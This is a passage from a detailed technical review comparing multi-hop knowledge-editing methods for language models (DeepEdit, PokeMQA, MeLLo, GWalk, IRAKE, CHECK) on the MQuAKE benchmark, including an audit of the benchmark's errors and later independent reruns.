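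With the two OpenAI models, DeepEdit gained 13 to 18 percentage points over MeLLo on MQuAKE-CF-3K. With LLaMA-2-7B, it gained 11 points at batch size 100 but only 0.4 with the full memory, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 3,000 questions. A weaker model is a less reliable verifier, and a larger memory contains more edits that resemble the draft but don't belong in the chain. Because DeepEdit gives edits priority over the model's own steps, each wrongly accepted edit replaces one of those steps.

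Removing the conflicted instances helped DeepEdit much more than MeLLo. With GPT-3.5 and all edits in memory, DeepEdit's accuracy rose by nearly 16 points from MQuAKE-CF-3K to MQuAKE-2002, while MeLLo's rose by 5. If DeepEdit did about equally well in both tests on the instances they shared, it matched the recorded answer in only 6% or 7% of the conflicted ones. A method that follows the edits should score low on those instances, so the original set understated DeepEdit's lead.

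The largest gap is on MQuAKE-hard, where GPT-3.5 with 100 edited instances answered about 220 of the 429 questions correctly with DeepEdit and 16 with MeLLo. Wang and colleagues attribute this to DeepEdit's better handling of several edits at once. The design of the set probably also helps, though they don't discuss it. Each question has four hops and four edits, so every fact in the chain is an edit, and a rule that prefers edits to the model's own knowledge is correct at every step. MQuAKE-hard therefore tests whether a method can find and order edits, but not whether it can reject a plausible edit and keep the model's own answer, which is where such a rule would do harm.

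Some of the paper's summary figures don't match its table, though both show DeepEdit outscoring MeLLo. For MQuAKE-CF-3K at batch size 100, the text gives relative gains over MeLLo of 69% for GPT-3.5, 58% for text-davinci-003 and 52% for LLaMA-2. These percentages are right but matched to the wrong models. In the table, the gains are 69% for LLaMA-2, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for text-davinci-003. For MQuAKE-hard, the text gives DeepEdit's score as ten times MeLLo's with GPT-3.5 and twelve times with text-davinci-003, but the ratios in the table are about 14 and 11.

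### How much the constraints contribute

To see what each constraint adds, the researchers removed them one at a time at batch size 100. They also tested the verifiers separately on 8,000 pairs of sentences, half of them valid. The table shows both results (in %):

| Constraint | DeepEdit's accuracy without it | Verifier accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Verifier accuracy, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 46.1 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
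| Coherence | 42.9 | 91.5 | 77.9 |
| Receptiveness | 45.2 | 92.2 | 86.3 |
| Pertinence | 46.6 | 86.7 | 78.2 |

The paper compares the first column with 49.1% for the complete method and labels the model GPT-3.5. But in the main results GPT-3.5 scored 47.2%, and text-davinci-003 scored 49.1%. If the researchers ran this experiment on text-davinci-003, removing a constraint lowered the score by 2.5 to 6.2 points. If the label is right and the baseline is wrong, removing pertinence lowered it by only 0.6 points and removing conciseness by 1.1, differences that could easily be due to chance. Coherence matters most in both cases.

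Even without the coherence constraint, DeepEdit was more than ten points ahead of MeLLo, so no single constraint explains most of its lead. The constraints may overlap, with one verifier catching what another would have caught. But DeepEdit also uses a shorter prompt than MeLLo, retrieves two edits instead of one, and prefers valid edits. The researchers didn't test these differences separately or remove all four constraints at once.

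A candidate step must pass all four tests, so the verifiers may reject many valid steps even though their accuracies look high. If the errors were independent and equally common on valid and invalid pairs, GPT-3.5 would accept a valid step only 68% of the time, and LLaMA-2-7B only 43%. The errors probably overlap somewhat, which would raise both rates, but the gap between the models may help explain why LLaMA-2 benefited less.

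The test was also easier than the verifiers' real task. Wang and colleagues made the invalid pairs by combining sentences from different instances, which are usually unrelated. In use, the verifiers must reject edits that DeepEdit retrieved because they resemble the current step. It is also unclear why unrelated pairs count as invalid for two of the constraints. Such sentences don't repeat each other, so they satisfy conciseness, and they rarely contradict each other, so they mostly satisfy receptiveness. The researchers had considered training a classifier for each constraint, but rejected the idea as inefficient in data and time.

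The paper says the constraints make the model's reasoning more coherent, but supports this with individual examples, since its accuracy scores count only final answers. Liu and colleagues later scored the reasoning chains too and found DeepEdit's Hop-Acc far below its final-answer accuracy.

### Questions that no edit should affect

A method that favours edits might also change answers that should stay the same. To check this, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions of MQuAKE-CF-3K with only the edits from other instances. The unedited model answered 55.7% correctly, compared with 55.5% for DeepEdit and 54.2% for MeLLo. DeepEdit did no measurable harm, though its small lead over MeLLo could be due to chance.

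The DeepEdit paper assumes that edits from other instances leave the right answers unchanged, but its own count of 998 conflicts calls this into question. It also doesn't state how many edits were in memory. If there were only a few, the retrieved sentences would often have little to do with the subject and be easy to reject.

A second check used CounterFact, a benchmark of invented single-fact edits. It includes questions about neighbouring facts, which had the same object as the edited fact before the edit and should stay the same after it. With all the edits applied, LLaMA-2-7B scored 84.1% on these questions with DeepEdit and 82.7% with MeLLo, compared with 85.3% without editing. MEMIT scored 80.9% and MEND 57.8%. Each of these questions concerns a single fact, so DeepEdit had fewer chances to insert a wrong edit than on a four-hop question, where it could do so at every step.

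## Errors in the benchmark and later tests of both methods, 2024 to 2026

The PokeMQA and DeepEdit papers both report large leads over MeLLo on MQuAKE-CF-3K, but the PokeMQA paper counts a question as correct if the model answers any of its three phrasings correctly, while the DeepEdit paper counts only the first phrasing. With GPT-3.5 and 100 instances edited, MeLLo scored 40.87% in the PokeMQA paper and 29.9% in the DeepEdit paper. Different batches or prompts may explain part of that gap. Only later work compares the two methods directly.

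Which method scores higher can depend on how correct answers are counted. In *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), Simon and Ewetz tested both methods on three small open models and four versions of MQuAKE. PokeMQA beat DeepEdit in ten of the twelve comparisons when a correct answer to any one phrasing of a question was enough, but in only six when each phrasing counted separately. On MQuAKE-T with GPT-J, for example, PokeMQA led by 59.4% to 55.8% on the first count and trailed by 31.0% to 41.9% on the second. With Vicuna-7B, it led on both counts.

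### The audit of MQuAKE

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, checked the whole benchmark for errors and presented the results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. (Shaochen Zhong led this audit, and Zexuan Zhong led the original MQuAKE paper.) The team included two authors of PokeMQA and two of DeepEdit, and the first authors of MQuAKE confirmed the findings. There were five kinds of error:

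- Some edits spoil unedited instances. One edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen. Another instance, which is not among the edited ones, asks on which continent his country lies, and its recorded answer is still Asia. With 100 instances edited, conflicts of this kind affected 2,013 of the other 2,900.
- Some edits spoil other edited instances. One edit makes Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, the official language of Helsinki. Another instance asks who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque is based. Its recorded answer is William Shakespeare, because its own edit makes him the creator of Finnish. With both edits in force, the right answer is Tolkien. These conflicts affected 14 of 100 edited instances, 265 of 1,000 and 998 of 3,000.
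- Some questions lack information. One should ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings ask for Mohler's own religion, so a method has no reason to look for an edit to the employer. The audit found 672 such instances.
- Some edits contradict each other directly. One makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, and two others make it Fiat. Only these three instances are affected.
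- Four instances are duplicates.

The audit's most striking figure is that up to 76% of MQuAKE is corrupted. This refers to the unedited instances of MQuAKE-T: when 100 instances are edited, 1,421 of the 1,868 conflict with an edit. The usual protocol scores only edited instances, so these conflicts leave the main results of both papers untouched. The other errors do affect them:

| Error | Results affected |
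|---|---|
| Edits that spoil unedited instances | DeepEdit's check on questions that no edit should affect |
| Edits that spoil other edited instances | Both papers' CF-3K results with 100 or all instances edited |
| Missing information | All results on CF-3K, MQuAKE-T and MQuAKE-2002, including those with one instance edited |
| Contradictions and duplicates | Too few to matter |

Errors in the benchmark probably have little effect on PokeMQA's results on MQuAKE-T. When all the edits are applied together, only one edited instance conflicts with another, although 233 questions lack information.

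Wrong answers in CF-3K could account for nearly all of the decline in PokeMQA's accuracy with GPT-3.5 as more instances were edited. Its accuracy fell from 67.3% with one instance edited to 45.9% with all of them edited. If it had still answered 67.3% of the 2,002 unconflicted questions correctly and matched none of the wrong answers to the other 998, it would have scored 44.9%, slightly less than it did. The same calculation for 100 edited instances gives 57.9%, and PokeMQA scored 56.0%. Failures to retrieve the right edit from a large memory probably still played some part, because the conflicted questions tend to be longer and PokeMQA would have missed more of them anyway.

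With GPT-3.5 and 100 instances edited, DeepEdit scored 47.2% on CF-3K and 60.1% on MQuAKE-2002, the version without conflicts. If 14% of instances conflict at that batch size, removing them could raise the CF-3K score only to about 55%. The rest of the gain probably comes from MQuAKE-2002's shorter questions.

The audit also weakens the evidence that DeepEdit leaves unedited facts alone. When the memory held only other instances' edits, DeepEdit scored about the same as the unedited model. If the memory had held 100 instances' edits, a method that applied them correctly would have given answers different from the recorded ones on many of the questions. Either the memory was much smaller, or DeepEdit failed to apply edits that it should have applied.

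The MQuAKE team revised the benchmark in September 2024, after the audit team had contacted them. The revision, MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2, removes the direct contradictions as well as the conflicts between edited instances. According to Shaochen Zhong and colleagues, it still contains 633 questions with missing information and 17 duplicates. It has 729 four-hop questions instead of 1,000, which makes it a little easier. Neither the PokeMQA paper nor the DeepEdit paper reports results on it. Yao and colleagues used it to test CaKE, but MeLLo was the only prompt-based method in their comparison.

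### Overfitting and GWalk

*MQuAKE-Remastered* states in its abstract that many methods "try to overfit" the benchmark, but the body of the paper says only that any resulting advantage "remains to be confirmed". It names PokeMQA because its detector was trained on the part of MQuAKE-CF outside the test set, and two other methods because they look up facts in Wikidata, the source of MQuAKE. The criticism of PokeMQA is fair but limited, since the detector was trained on the same few relations as the test set but not on the test edits. The paper doesn't name DeepEdit, whose verifier prompts also contain a few example pairs from MQuAKE.

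As an alternative, the audit team offers GWalk (short for GraphWalk), which needs no training. It stores edits as triples in a graph instead of as sentences, and works as follows:

1. GWalk extracts the subject from the question, and the language model lists the relations to follow. For "What is the official language of the country where Karl Alvarez holds citizenship?", these are citizenship and official language.
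2. GWalk looks for a sufficiently similar subject in the graph, and then for a sufficiently similar relation attached to it.
3. If it finds both, it takes the edited object as the answer to that hop. Otherwise the language model answers from its own knowledge.
4. The answer becomes the next subject, and GWalk repeats the search with the next relation.

Matching the subject first avoids some of the errors that come from comparing whole sentences. In one of the paper's examples, MeLLo answered a question about Twitter's chief executive by retrieving an edit about the chief executive of CBS, because the sentences were similar. GWalk found the edit attached to Twitter.

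GWalk depends more on the benchmark's peculiarities than the paper suggests. MQuAKE's questions were generated from chains of triples, so they are unusually well suited to a method that turns them back into triples. The paper lists among its limitations that many real facts do not fit into triples.

### Scores on corrected data

To correct the benchmark, the audit team rewrote all the questions with Llama-3.1-405B. For each question, they also hid any edit from another instance that would change one of its unedited hops. The table shows multi-hop accuracy on the corrected CF-3K (in %). With 100 instances edited, the first figure is for edited instances and the second for unedited ones:

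| Model | MeLLo, 100 | DeepEdit, 100 | GWalk, 100 | MeLLo, all | DeepEdit, all | GWalk, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.0 / 18.3 | below 1 | 54.0 / 61.1 | 6.8 | below 1 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.0 / 18.5 | below 1 | 47.0 / 62.5 | 15.9 | below 1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 / below 1 | 11.0 / 17.5 | 67.0 / 77.1 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0 / 40.2 | 5.0 / 30.6 | 65.0 / 65.3 | 23.1 | 5.4 | 66.7 |

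The scores below 1% show mainly that the models could not follow the prompt. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues report that the models often produced irrelevant text or ignored the format of the examples, as Llama-3 did with MeLLo. The Qwen result is stronger evidence against DeepEdit, because MeLLo worked with the same model and scored much higher. Even so, none of these models resembles the OpenAI models on which DeepEdit clearly led. The DeepEdit paper had itself reported almost no gain over MeLLo on CF-3K with LLaMA-2-7B and the full memory.

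The results also cast doubt on the claim that DeepEdit leaves other facts alone. With Qwen, DeepEdit's accuracy on unedited instances fell from 36.4% when one instance was edited to 30.6% when 100 were, while MeLLo's stayed at about 40%. With Llama-3, DeepEdit's accuracy fell from 22.9% to 17.5% over the same range, and to 15.0% when 1,000 instances were edited.

The audit tests PokeMQA in only one setting, a conflict-free set of 6,334 edited instances, split into a training part and a test part, with all the edits in memory. With Vicuna, PokeMQA scored 30.8% on the training part and 3.3% on the test part, and with Mistral 27.4% and 4.0%. Overfitting may account for some of this drop. But GWalk, which has no training, also fell from 62.1% to 44.6% with Vicuna, so the test part is harder too. The 3.3% is also hard to reconcile with PokeMQA's other results. Gu and colleagues reported 31.6%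 with Vicuna on the uncorrected CF-3K with all instances edited, and Simon and Ewetz later obtained 31.0%. A fault in the audit's set-up is at least as likely as overfitting this severe.

On unedited instances, PokeMQA's accuracy was 1.59% with Vicuna and 69.84% with Mistral. These percentages correspond to 1 and 44 correct answers out of 63, and most of the other scores on unedited instances also fit a total of 63. If the group is that small, these scores are weak evidence of how well PokeMQA preserves other facts.

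The audit team also measured how much each correction helped GWalk, using Llama-3.1-8B. With all instances edited, rewriting only the questions raised accuracy from 39.6% to 45.1%, removing only the conflicts between edited instances raised it to 71.4%, and correcting every error raised it to 71.5%. The faulty questions seem to affect accuracy much less than the conflicts do. The count of 672 faulty questions may also be too high, because the team found them by searching for synonyms of each relation and acknowledges that its lists were incomplete.

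With 100 instances edited, removing the conflicts raised GWalk's accuracy on those instances from 38% to 70%, a gain of 32 points. If only 14 of the 100 had conflicts, correcting them could add at most 14 points, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. It says the team changed the data again after these runs, so the final version may give slightly different scores.

### Independent reruns

Two other groups have tested PokeMQA and DeepEdit side by side. Liu and colleagues did so in the paper that introduced IRAKE, their own method, and Simon and Ewetz did so for theirs, CHECK. These are the accuracies on MQuAKE-2002, where any of the three phrasings counts (in %). Liu and colleagues had all the edits in memory, while Simon and Ewetz don't state their batch size:

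| Test | Model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | PokeMQA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 14.3 | 17.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 (IRAKE) |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.9 | 38.1 | 44.8 | 50.5 (IRAKE) |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 17.2 | 20.5 | 34.7 | 46.8 (IRAKE) |
| Simon and Ewetz | GPT-J | 17.2 | 27.2 | 20.0 | 56.6 (CHECK) |
| Simon and Ewetz | Vicuna-7B | 9.8 | 20.6 | 40.5 | 63.7 (CHECK) |
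| Simon and Ewetz | Falcon-7B | 10.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 52.8 (CHECK) |

PokeMQA usually scores higher than DeepEdit, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it did so on both datasets, with every model and batch size. Its Hop-Acc was also higher. With Llama-3 and all the edits in memory, PokeMQA's Hop-Acc on MQuAKE-2002 was 25.0%, compared with 9.5% for DeepEdit.

However, these reruns may underrate DeepEdit. The DeepEdit paper reported 53.7% on the same data with GPT-3.5, counting only the first phrasing. Liu and colleagues got 20.5% with GPT-4o-mini, even though they used the more generous rule. On MQuAKE-hard, the two figures were 48.0% and 7.2%. The gap suggests that DeepEdit's prompts worked less well with the newer model or that the reimplementation differed from the original. Simon and Ewetz allowed DeepEdit five retrieved edits per step instead of its default two, which gave its verifiers more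 chances to accept a wrong one.

DeepEdit was also slow in Liu and colleagues' tests. With Llama-3, it took an average of 18.1 seconds per question, about two and a half times as long as MeLLo and more than three times as long as PokeMQA. The most likely reason is the verifiers' extra calls to the language model, although the DeepEdit paper had called this overhead negligible.

Each group blames a different weakness, and Liu and colleagues blame edit skipping. To prevent it, IRAKE searches the memory before it breaks up the question. It then shows the model the single-fact question for a promising edit, so that the model can word its subquestion to match. IRAKE uses PokeMQA's retrieval method, which makes comparing the two unusually informative. Removing these hints lowered IRAKE's accuracy on MQuAKE-2002 from 55.2% to 42.1%, so they account for most of its lead over PokeMQA. On four-hop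 questions with an edit in a middle hop, the hints also raised the share of needed edits that IRAKE found from 47.6% to 56.7%. These results are good evidence that edit skipping causes errors, though the hints may also help by revealing which facts have edits.

IRAKE also gives the model solved examples drawn from all 9,218 instances of MQuAKE-CF, some of which may be test questions. Any such overlap could explain only a small part of its lead, since it still scored 51.6% without the examples.

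Simon and Ewetz blame the lack of a check on how the model breaks up a question. CHECK labels the input and output of each relation as a person, place or thing. If one relation produces a place and the next needs a person, CHECK reorders the relations or prompts the model for a new list. Simon and Ewetz never ran CHECK without this step, so their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. CHECK also stores and retrieves edits differently from PokeMQA and DeepEdit, and most of its lists passed the check at the first attempt. They chose its retrieval threshold using the first 100 test instances. The check can also miss a common error, because a list that leaves out a relation may still have matching types.

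Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, tested how well PokeMQA handles irrelevant edits. Because PokeMQA had done poorly with Qwen2.5-7B, they ran it on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model than those in the other reruns. The memory held the edits relevant to a question and, in the harder settings, a few similar but irrelevant ones. Without the extra edits, PokeMQA correctly answered 84.1% of two-hop questions, 61.4% of three-hop questions and 16.0% of four-hop questions. In the hardest setting, these figures fell to 78.3%, 49.4% and 9.1%.

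Similar edits lower PokeMQA's accuracy, but these results don't show whether the detector or the language model causes the errors. The three starting scores are also surprisingly low, averaging 53.8%, while PokeMQA had reached 67.3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 and one instance edited. The four-hop score in particular suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring, which required an exact match.

Wu and colleagues present their own method, Reason-KE, as far more robust, with an average accuracy of 90.2%. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B to judge the relevance of each edit and reason to an answer in a single pass. They trained it on all 9,218 instances of MQuAKE-CF and tested it on CF-3K. They state that the two sets do not overlap, but CF-3K is a subset of MQuAKE-CF, so the model had probably seen every test question in training. Its lead over PokeMQA is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust.

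In 1,852 of the 3,000 instances in CF-3K, one of the edits states the final answer, so a method can sometimes succeed by copying it. Without irrelevant edits, PokeMQA scored 60.2% on these instances. Its overall average implies that it scored about 44% on the rest.

### Newer models

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the most capable model in any of these reruns, and it is not a reasoning model. No known 2026 test runs PokeMQA or DeepEdit on a current reasoning model. Research on MQuAKE has not generally moved to such models. In January 2026, for example, He and colleagues were still using GPT-J, which dates from 2021.

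A stronger model would not necessarily do better with invented edits. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was better than Llama-3-8B at finding the relevant edits for IRAKE, but its final accuracy was lower (46.8% against 55.2%). Its responses also contained doubts about the edits more often, such as whether Angri is really the capital of the United Kingdom. DeepEdit might have the same problem, because its language model has to approve every edit. PokeMQA's detector makes that decision without the language model, but the model must still accept the edited answer and continue from it.

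Current models could also read every edit before answering, with no detector or search, which was impractical for most models in 2023. Liu and colleagues counted 23,540 tokens in the whole edit memory used in their tests, few enough to fit easily into a current model's prompt. The audit tried two methods of this kind on models with seven to eight billion parameters, but the methods mostly ran out of computer memory or scored below 1%. None of the reruns compared PokeMQA or DeepEdit with this approach on a model that can handle long prompts well.
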